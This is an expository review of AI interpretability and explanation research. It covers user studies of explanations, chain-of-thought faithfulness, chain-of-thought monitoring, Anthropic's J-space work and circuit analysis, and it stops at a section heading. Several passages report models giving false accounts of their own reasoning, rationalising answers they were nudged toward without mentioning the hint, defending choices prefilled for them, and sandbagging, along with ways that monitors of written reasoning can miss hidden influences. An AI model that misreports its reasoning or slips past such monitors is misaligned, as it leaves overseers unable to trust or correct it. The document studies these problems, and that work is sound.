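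The asthma rule came from a different model trained on the same records, not from the network itself. It described that model faithfully and revealed a misleading pattern in the records that any accurate model might have learned. The researchers later fitted a newer kind of readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each characteristic, and found that a history of chest pain or heart disease also lowered the predicted risk. According to the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they believe the 1990s network had learned these patterns too, but they didn't know it at the time. If they had corrected the network only for asthma, it would still have been dangerous.

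The prediction could still be true. The abstract describes the pattern as "not necessarily right or wrong", because that depends on how the prediction will be used. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) says such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how likely a patient is to die given the care that such patients usually get, but a doctor deciding whether to send the patient home wants to know what would happen without that care. The same true account of the model therefore supports the insurer's conclusion and undermines the doctor's.

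### The link between model and world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that knowing how a model relates to the world matters more than knowing how it works inside. The paper is about understanding, not justified belief, but much of the argument applies to both. Sullivan begins with a model that anyone can follow. To study why neighbourhoods become segregated, Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. Whenever more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square, and he repeated this until no coin had to move. The board ended up segregated, even though the rule allowed a coin to stay where a large majority of its neighbours were of the other kind.

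Every step of this model is visible, but it explains only how a city could become segregated. To explain why real cities are segregated, researchers had to find out whether people do move house for the reasons in the model, and they took many years to find even limited evidence that people do. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". If all segregation had turned out to result from institutional racism, the model would have been just as transparent but would have explained nothing about real cities.

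She then compares three neural networks that she takes to be equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy, and its developers reported that it did better than dermatologists. Extensive evidence already linked a mole's appearance to melanoma, so Sullivan thinks doctors can gain understanding from this network, at least for the mostly white patients it was trained on. The second, Deep Patient, predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It was unexpectedly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the fact that a patient was tested is weak evidence about their health. To Sullivan, this suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests and that its link to the causes of disease remains uncertain.

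The third network guessed sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five images of each person, it correctly identified which of two men was gay 91 per cent of the time, and which of two women was gay 83 per cent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But they also noted that the network relied partly on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones. Its accuracy therefore gave almost no support to the theory.

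Sullivan is clearly right that transparency isn't enough, as the checkerboard shows. It's less clear that opacity matters as little as she suggests, because her own verdicts depend on knowing roughly what each network responds to. She says that saliency maps can expose a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them, and she thinks this sort of general knowledge is enough, but it is still knowledge of the model's reasoning. Suppose the mole network responded to the rulers that dermatologists had laid beside suspicious moles. The evidence connecting the look of moles with cancer would then be irrelevant. There are two links to establish, one from the output to some feature of the image and one from that feature to the disease, and medical research can supply only the second.

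The amount of transparency needed may also depend on what someone hopes to understand. An opaque network can show that medical records contain enough information to predict schizophrenia, but understanding why they do would require knowing which patterns the network uses. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, moves away from the comparison with Schelling's toy model and treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without explaining what produces it. Sullivan gives opacity a larger role in another paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, where she argues that when mistakes would be more serious, people need both stronger evidence from outside the model and more transparency within it.

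### Discovery and proof

Duede, who doubted that a network is like a telescope or an expert, thinks opacity is a problem when scientists present a network's output as a finding in its own right, as they do with predicted protein structures, but not when they use the network only to get ideas. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) applies a distinction that philosophers have drawn since Hans Reichenbach in the 1930s between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true.

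The main example comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometric properties and its signature, a number derived from an algebraic description of the knot. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. This made a connection very likely but didn't show what it was. They then used an attribution method, which measured how sensitive the network's error was to each geometric quantity, and found that three quantities mattered most. They used these to construct a new quantity, the "natural slope", and conjectured how it was related to the signature. Their first conjecture was false for some knots, but they proved a corrected version.

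The proof doesn't rely on the network. If the attribution method had picked out the wrong quantities, the mathematicians would have wasted some time, but they wouldn't have proved a false theorem. An explanation used this way only needs to be right often enough to be worth following up.

Outside mathematics, the follow-up is an experiment or new data. Hu and colleagues make this a general rule for interpretability. In their view, a mechanism found in a model is at first only a source of hypotheses about the world, even if the account of the model is correct. A network can predict its data well using a computation quite different from the process that generated the data. Someone who finds a circuit in a network trained on proteins has learned something about the network, but still needs laboratory experiments to test what it suggests about proteins.

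Oh (2024) takes a more optimistic view of what explanations contribute, called computational interpretabilism. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* defends methods that explain a model after training, such as LIME and saliency maps, as legitimate sources of scientific knowledge. Durán's computational reliabilism holds that tests and scientific practice can justify trust in a method, and Oh applies this idea to the explanation methods themselves. Two principles support the defence. "Mediated understanding" means that knowledge comes from going back and forth between the model, the explanation, expertise in the field and new measurements. "Bounded factivity" means that an explanation may be only approximately true, so long as its users say where the approximation holds.

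Oh's example is a study of pancreatic tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Most research on the disease focuses on beta cells, which make insulin. But the best model depended more on other cells and on nerve tissue, and the explanations also pointed to fat cells. The researchers then measured the distance from fat cells to the islets, the clusters that contain the beta cells. The distance was significantly shorter in people with diabetes, even after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. The researchers suggested that substances released by the fat cells might affect the islets.

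Critics of these methods say that an approximate account of a model may be wrong exactly where it matters, and that it encourages false confidence. Oh replies that all scientific models simplify, and that human experts are also prone to confirmation bias. The comparison with scientific models is fair up to a point, but Oh concedes that the framework has no measurable standard for how close an approximation must be. The diabetes study also offers less support for the explanations than it seems to. It shows that explanations can lead to useful findings, but leaves open whether these explanations represented the model accurately. The belief about fat cells is justified by the measured distances, so it would be just as well supported if the explanations had misrepresented the model but happened to highlight the same tissue.

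### Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

The discussion so far concerns what someone could reasonably conclude from an explanation, while experiments test what people actually conclude. If explanations help in practice, people who see them should accept right answers more often, wrong answers less often, or both.

In early studies, people who saw an AI's explanations made better decisions than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of these studies the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one, people identified deceptive reviews 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and the two together 75 per cent. When the AI is that much better, anything that persuades people to agree with it will raise their scores, whether or not it helps them judge.

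Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. The 1,626 participants either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, and other groups also saw explanations, either words that LIME had highlighted or reasons that a person had written. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the answer and confidence level were right 89 per cent of the time, and people who also saw highlighted words 88 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve on showing the confidence level in any of the three tasks.

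For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, however, highlighted words improved people's accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because the AI made mistakes on book reviews that most people would not have made, so participants learned to be wary.

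Language models explain themselves in fluent prose, which might be more useful than highlighted words, or merely more persuasive. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no style questions along with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. This is how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

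| Shown with Theta's answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

People agreed more with the wrong answers to begin with because Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as they conclude, but by 11 points for right answers and less than 5 for wrong ones. Averaged over both kinds of answer, participants' accuracy rose from 44.5 to 47.7 per cent. An explanation was therefore a little like the tool that reports "lesion" somewhat more often when the lesion matters. Sources alone raised accuracy more, to 52.6 per cent, even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one.

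Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, including the one about Brazil. People agreed with the wrong answer 83.3 per cent of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7 per cent of the time when it wasn't. So contradictions put some people off, but most of the time people still accepted an answer that its own explanation showed to be wrong.

Studies like this usually count agreement with a wrong answer as "overreliance", a term that a researcher who writes as Jessica on a Columbia University statistics blog objects to. Someone may correctly judge that an AI is more likely to be right than she is, and accept an answer that turns out to be wrong. In the lesion example, a doctor would often be reasonable to accept an answer after a report of "lesion", but about 15 per cent of those answers would still be wrong. Counting those cases as overreliance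 treats a reasonable decision as a bad one because of how it turned out. The objection doesn't explain why readers accepted the self-contradictory answers, though, since they had evidence of a mistake in front of them.

People notice some faults in reasoning much more readily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an image and a short description of a situation, followed by an AI's reasoning and verdict on whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers had altered some of the chains of reasoning. When a chain contained a contradiction, 69 per cent of people reported an error, and 66 per cent did when it contained an invented detail. Only 39 per cent reported an error when a crucial step was missing, compared with 15.5 per cent when the chain had no errors. Missing steps were also the most common fault in the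 unaltered reasoning of six models. A confident tone made people less likely to find errors, and their trust in the system was closely tied to whether they agreed with its verdict.

The most favourable result comes from *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), which asked 50 people to look for mistakes in solutions by GPT-5. The solutions came in six formats, and some contained a single error that the researchers had inserted. In the plain step-by-step format, participants identified the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time and reported an error in only 7.7 per cent of the correct solutions. Slightly more of them preferred a format that begins with a plan and then carries it out, but with that format participants found the faulty step only 57.1 per cent of the time and reported an error in 19.2 per cent of correct solutions. The sample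 was small and came from classes at one university. Lim and colleagues also say they don't treat the steps as a record of what the model computed. They tested whether people can check an argument, and people can do this well with short problems, clear steps and an instruction to look for errors.

Developers increasingly use other language models for this kind of checking, and these models can be misled too. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested models as judges of whether answers were correct. On one set of factual questions, 23.2 per cent of the answers were right, but Qwen3-8B, a small model, accepted 57.8 per cent. It accepted even more when it also saw the reasoning behind each answer. Seeing the reasoning also led weak judges to accept more answers in a set where half were right. The paper suggests that reasoning can go wrong at an early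 step and stay consistent afterwards, so most of what the judge reads is coherent even though the answer is false.

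## Can we rely on a model's own account of its reasoning?

People read a model's written steps both as an argument to check and as a record of what the model did. Trusting them as a record requires separate evidence.

It matters when the model produces the account. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can be part of the computation that produces the answer. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the activations pass once through a fixed number of layers, and the new token then becomes part of the input for the next. A model that needs more steps than its layers allow can write down an intermediate result and use it later. If it writes "17 × 6 = 102" and then has to add 9, it can take the 102 from the text.

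An explanation that comes after the answer can't have helped produce it. It might still be accurate, since attention heads give the model access to activations from earlier in the text, including some from when it was computing the answer. But the model doesn't have to use them. It can instead describe how people usually get from the question to the answer, which anyone could do after seeing only those two things.

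### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where researchers could compare a model's explanation of its reasoning with the computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models, to add 36 and 59, and traced which features activated which others as it produced the output "95".

They found two parallel paths. In the first, which approximated the sum, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. In the second, which handled the last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5, much like an entry in a memorised table. Together they point to 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

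The last-digit feature was also active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This change is good evidence that the feature does what they thought.

Anthropic's researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but the trace of this longer exchange contained the same features as before. According to Anthropic, the model learned to explain sums by imitating what people write, but had to learn to do them without such a guide. Nothing in training ensured that its explanations would match its methods.

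The reply gives a good argument for 95, but it is almost certainly false as an account of the model's reasoning, although Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. The reply could also mislead someone about how well the model will do on future sums. Carrying works for numbers of any length, but a rough estimate and a last digit aren't enough to determine the middle digits of a long number.

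A chain of thought can mislead in a similar way, even though the model writes it before the answer. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was computing the root of 64, and the trace showed that it was. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model couldn't work out. It wrote about using a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation. When the prompt added that a person had got 4 as the final answer, the model worked backwards. Its next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to fit. These are a few hand-picked examples, but they show that a model can write its steps before the answer and still derive them from it.

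### Hints that go unmentioned

Tracing even a short prompt took a few hours of human effort, so most studies of faithfulness look only at what models write. In a common design, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is A. If the hint makes the model switch to A, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

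Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often justified such answers without mentioning what had swayed them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. According to Jia and Mu's summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), these models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a figure of 39 per cent from Chen's study for one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, so the rate evidently varied.

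*Lie to Me* also reran the experiment on DeepSeek-R1 and measured a faithfulness rate of 74.8 per cent. It attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of what counts as acknowledging a hint. A single percentage for a model's "faithfulness" therefore means little without the details of the test. Even under the broader definition, R1 did not acknowledge the hint in about one in four of the answers that a hint had influenced. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models did.

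A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint is stronger evidence that the hint had no effect if the model usually acknowledges the hints that sway it. Suppose hints sway 30 per cent of a model's answers, and the model never mentions a hint that had no effect. If it acknowledges 74.8 per cent of the hints that sway it, the missing mention lowers the probability that the hint mattered from 30 to about 10 per cent. If it acknowledges 39 per cent, the probability falls only to about 21 per cent.

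A model's activations may contain information that its written reasoning leaves out. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes on a model's activations to predict whether it would use a hint. Probes applied before the model wrote its chain of thought did as well as a language model that read the whole chain, and probes applied afterward did better.

### Do hard problems force the reasoning into the text?

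Many of these tests use questions that a model can answer without writing out its reasoning, so the chain of thought contributes little to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains the failures, because the text rationalises an answer that the model has already computed. They argued that if a problem is too hard to solve without writing, the reasoning has to go through the text, where someone can monitor it.

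Jia and Mu tested whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step in the chain of thought, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If it then reached a wrong answer, it had probably relied on the altered step. Otherwise, it had either ignored the step or corrected it. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, followed the error to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time on school maths problems, 22.3 per cent on general knowledge questions and 40.9 per cent on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Its usual accuracy on these sets was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 per cent. The kinds of error used in the maths problems differed from those used in the other sets, so Jia and Mu also put wrong numbers into difficult arithmetic problems. The model followed the error in these problems 64.5 per cent of the time.

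Emmons and colleagues seem to be right that models depend more on their written reasoning when problems are hard, though the effect was weaker in a small model trained specifically for reasoning. But the written reasoning may still omit some of what the answer depends on.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, looked for such omissions. In one task, a model had to decide which of ten thyroid conditions a patient had. They counted the chain of thought as necessary only if the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the right diagnosis without it, which rules out the possibility that it was justifying an answer it already had. They then deleted one item from the patient's record, such as the patient's sex, and compared the results. If the model is right at a rate p₁ with the item and p₀ without it, the share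 of its correct answers that the item influenced is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

For example, if the rates are 50 and 40 per cent, R is 0.2. If fewer than a fifth of the chains leading to correct answers use the patient's sex in their reasoning, some of them must omit an influence.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of Qwen3-8B's correct answers for which the chain of thought was necessary, and an entry headed "query on thyroxine", a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24 per cent. The chains almost never used either item in their reasoning.

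Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model took an item such as the patient's sex into account only at the end, in a step too simple to need writing down. They took chains of reasoning generated without the item and inserted it at the point where the model settled on an answer. This had only about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the working itself, although the working didn't mention the item. The mechanism is still unknown, but the item may have shifted many steps slightly.

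This is strong evidence against the general claim that any reasoning a model needs to do will be visible in its text. However, the evidence comes from harmless influences on models with at most 31 billion weights, and it can't show which particular answers an item influenced. Bürger and colleagues still expect a narrower version of the claim to hold, in which the monitored behaviour shows up in the text if the behaviour itself takes many consecutive steps, as working out a complicated plan would. They think Emmons and colleagues, whose monitors did almost perfectly, were probably testing cases like this.

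Even text that helps a model may not be a valid derivation of its answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained very small models on artificial maths problems for which a program could check every step. On problems no longer than those in training, correct answers nearly always came with valid working. On the longest problems, 31.6 per cent of correct answers came with invalid working, and more than half of these faulty solutions had correct grammar and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. Another model, trained on solutions with about a tenth of the text scrambled, was as accurate as the original even on long problems, but none of its working passed the check.

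When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on solutions to unrelated problems, the models could still answer short questions, but on long ones they did little better than always answering zero. The content of the text evidently helped with hard problems, though it didn't have to be valid. The researchers don't conclude that chains of thought are useless, or that the models did no useful reasoning internally.

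### What a monitor can catch

A developer may not need a complete account of a model's reasoning. A chain of thought that reveals cheating is enough to catch a model that cheats. Researchers use the term monitorability for how accurately someone can predict a chosen property of a model's behaviour from what they can see. Bürger and colleagues write that monitors reading chains of thought were very good at catching models that cheated on coding tasks, but had mixed success with sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

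*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for one of these properties can't replace evidence for the other. It gives an example of an evaluation in which a rule that used only the final answer did as well as a monitor, so the monitor's success was no evidence that the reasoning text had helped. To show that the text helps, researchers have to compare a monitor given the text with one that isn't.

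A plan to cheat in a model's written reasoning is a good reason to investigate. The absence of such a plan is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, particularly if the concern is a slight bias rather than an elaborate scheme.

### Finding the words a model is ready to output

In July 2026, Anthropic published research that used a method called the Jacobian lens to find a small set of internal states that its Claude models can both report and reason with. The full paper is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is a short summary.

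At each layer, a language model holds an activation for every position in the text. Only after the last layer does it convert an activation into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The lens estimates how an activation h from an earlier layer would affect those scores, now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, in this case of how much each number in the last layer would change if each number in the earlier layer changed slightly. The researchers averaged these tables over a thousand prompts to get one matrix, J, for each layer. The lens is then

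softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where W is the model's own conversion from activations to scores, "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of words.

Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. The activation tends to make the model output the words near the top of the list in many contexts, whether or not it does so in this one. Unlike a verbalizer, the lens needs no second language model. The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of an activation that a few of these word patterns, typically up to 25, can reproduce. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations.

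In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens listed "soccer" just before the model answered. When they swapped the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby". This result alone isn't very surprising, since the lens selects patterns by their effect on words. The researchers therefore split the model's pattern for a concept into the small part inside the J-space and the much larger remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

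The researchers also tested introspection with a prompt saying that someone might have inserted a thought into the model's activations. When they added the pattern for "lightning" while the model was processing the question, it later reported a thought about lightning. It named the inserted concept in most trials. When they inserted nothing but began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already listed while the model was reading the prompt. So the model could be right about the content of a state but wrong about where it came from.

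More surprisingly, the model also reasons with these states. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to identify the animal, and the lens listed "spider" although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for spider with the one for ant changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps like this gave the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, applied the lens to a similar prompt in an open Google model and also found "spiders" in the middle layers, before words about anatomy appeared.

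### What happens without them

The researchers disabled the J-space by removing the ten strongest word patterns at each position over a range of layers, sparing any word the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage. On questions that needed two steps, its accuracy fell almost to zero under the heaviest removal. Its summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an intact smaller model. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, which suggests that a chain of thought can partly substitute for the J-space.

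A narrower intervention showed that a model can use the same information in two ways. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

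Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare these findings with their theory that a limited workspace in the brain makes selected information available to many separate processes. They accept that the J-space does something similar, but dispute how close the match is. They say that information enters the brain's workspace all at once or not at all, and that the research had not fully established this for Claude. Later tests with ambiguous inputs showed the model switching sharply to one interpretation in its middle layers. Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 concepts was too many, since people can hold only three or four items in mind. Further analysis suggested that many of the words overlapped and stood for about six distinct ideas. The J-space still differs from the brain's workspace in two other ways. It has no units of its own, and the model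 has no loops that keep activity going within a single pass through its layers.

These objections affect the comparison with brains more than the evidence about self-report. A more serious problem for that evidence is that the lens may miss some concepts. It can identify only those that correspond to a single token, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. The model could still be able to report a state that is missing from the list.

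### Which processes can a model report?

If the J-space works as the researchers think, a model can report one part of a computation accurately but lack the information to report another. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. A model might therefore report correctly that it reached 21 first, yet be unable to report how it added 4 and 17. Dehaene and Naccache think the case of 36 + 59 may reflect this kind of limit, though they say the evidence is still thin. They point out that people can introspect mainly on slow, step-by-step thinking, and often invent explanations for the rest.

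Models can do this too. The researchers gave a Claude model choices between two options and wrote the start of each reply themselves, picking the option the model normally rejected. The word "but" then appeared strongly in the J-space, yet the model still argued for that option in 88 per cent of cases. When the researchers started a reply with a factual mistake or a choice that didn't fit a described person, the model argued for it only 3 per cent of the time. Someone reading the first set of replies would have seen the model confidently defend a choice that the researchers had made.

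Asking a question can also change which states a model can report. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered correctly. The correct answer doesn't show that the model had the number in a reportable form while it was breaking the lines, or that it could describe how it decided where to break them.

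The researchers warn that a harmful behaviour might also bypass the J-space if training reinforces it until it becomes automatic. The model could then give a sincere-sounding account that omits the behaviour, and the lens might not show it either.

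## How is an explanation tested against the network it describes?

Anthropic's researchers traced an addition inside the network and replaced a feature to see what changed, which showed that Claude's claim to have carried the 1 was false. Researchers can check other explanations in much the same way, whether they are coloured maps, circuit diagrams or sentences. They disagree about how closely an explanation must match the network.

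### Must an explanation be exact?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against explaining a model with a second, simpler one, as LIME does. If the simple model always gave the same output as the original, nobody would need the original. If it agrees only 90 per cent of the time, for example, it is wrong about the original in the other 10 per cent of cases, and a user can't tell which cases those are. Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the original model.

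Even perfect agreement in outputs would not show that an explanation describes how the network works. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the rearrest scores from COMPAS and, because their model depended on race, accused COMPAS of depending on it too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a simple model can reproduce many of the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does. Rudin proposes using readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. For predicting rearrest, three rules based on age and past crimes are as accurate as COMPAS. But nobody has a readable model that can do what a large language model does, so the dilemma remains for these models.

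Some philosophers reply, much as Oh does, that scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they didn't interact. The van der Waals equation allows for their interactions and is more accurate, but the simpler law is close enough for many purposes, and physicists know when it fails. On this view, LIME's weighted sum is an idealised model of a network, which leaves out minor influences so that a reader can see the main ones.

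This reply shows that an inexact explanation can be useful, provided someone has found out where it fails, as physicists did for the gas law by measuring real gases. An idealised explanation may leave out minor causes, but it is wrong if it names a cause that has no effect, as in the COMPAS case.

The size of an explanation's error can also be measured precisely. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that adds two whole numbers, and an explanation of it that uses only multiples of ten. Suppose the explanation rounds every number down. For 17 and 26, it adds 10 and 20 to get 30, but the system's answer is 43, which rounds down to 40. The explanation is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5. An error of that size may be acceptable for estimating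 a shopping bill, but it would make the explanation useless for checking one.

### From finding information to describing a mechanism

Claims about how a network works range from modest to ambitious, and each needs its own test. Hu and colleagues set out principles for getting from an observation to a mechanism, and researchers can revisit these principles in any order.

| Claim | Test that supports it | Error it leaves open |
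|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe recovers it from the activations | The network may not use it |
| The network uses it | Removing or changing it alters the output | The component's job may be different from the one proposed |
| The component has a particular role | Interventions have the specific effects that this role predicts | The links between components may be wrong |
| The roles are organised in a certain way | Interventions on the paths between components | The account may fit only one model or one kind of input |
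| The pattern holds across conditions | Repeating the tests on other inputs, training runs and models | The pattern may hold at one level of detail and not at another |

Probes are the weakest of these tests. Language models can encode facts about grammar that their task doesn't require. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

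Interventions can mislead too. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, its song breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird soon recovers its song. The sudden silencing evidently disrupts downstream circuits, which makes the region look more important than it is. By contrast, when researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later components may partly make up for the loss, which makes the head look less important than it is.

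An experiment on mice shows how to test the way roles are organised. While a mouse waits to move, both halves of a brain region show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. Each half can therefore maintain the activity and restore it in the other, which nobody could have learned by silencing only one.

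All these results also depend on how researchers measure them. Patching can give different results depending on which input researchers copy activations from and which score they use. Hu and colleagues add that the choice of what to study, such as single units, features or circuits, is a hypothesis that may be wrong.

### Finding the circuit for a name

The most famous circuit in a language model is the indirect-object circuit, which completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences.

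The network could produce this result by listing the names so far, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues propose that 26 heads carry out roughly this procedure. Some detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this signal to keep the last group, the "name movers", from attending to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

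Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced the activation on one path between two components with the activation from a sentence with three unrelated names. If this greatly reduced the model's score for "Mary" relative to "John", the path mattered.

They also tested whether the early heads pass on the repeated name itself or the position where it first appeared. When they substituted activations carrying a different position, the right name's lead fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the heads that receive the signal. When they changed the name but kept the position, the fall was less than 8 per cent as large. This is good evidence that the early heads mainly pass on the position, because the results would have been reversed if they mainly passed on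 the name.

### Removing parts of the network

To find out whether the circuit was sufficient for the task, Wang and colleagues removed all the other heads. Setting a head's output to zero gave erratic results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on its usual value. They therefore replaced each output with its average over similar sentences that used unrelated names. The average keeps the information that a name is present but not which name it is.

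Wang and colleagues measured performance by F, the average amount by which the right name's score exceeded the wrong one's. The full model had an F of 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, reaching 87 per cent of the full performance. They call this "faithfulness", but the test compares only outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it behavioural faithfulness, which they distinguish from explanatory faithfulness. The circuit also relied on the network's other layers, which Wang and colleagues left in place, and the model can't do the task at all without most of those layers.

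To test whether the name movers were necessary, Wang and colleagues removed all of them. The right name's lead fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads that don't normally do the copying took over. The researchers suspect that the model learned to compensate because its training randomly switched parts of it off. So a network that still works without a component may nonetheless use that component when it is present.

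Backups also complicate sufficiency tests. Suppose a network contains two copies of a circuit, either of which is enough on its own, and an explanation describes only one. That copy would pass the test, but the explanation would be missing half the mechanism. Researchers can detect this by removing the described copy from both the explanation and the network. According to the explanation, the network should now fail, but it still works.

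Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a test of completeness. For any set K of heads in the circuit C, they removed K from the circuit and from the whole model M, and compared the results:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

If the circuit is complete, this difference should be small for every K. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only some. The differences were small for random sets and whole groups of heads, but a search for the worst sets found differences of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the full model's score. The circuit therefore describes much of what the model does under ordinary conditions, but it is incomplete.

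Sufficiency alone proves little, as a smaller circuit without the backup heads shows. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the larger circuit's. It was clearly less complete than the larger circuit, but this showed only when Wang and colleagues removed heads from it.

### Predicting a new mistake

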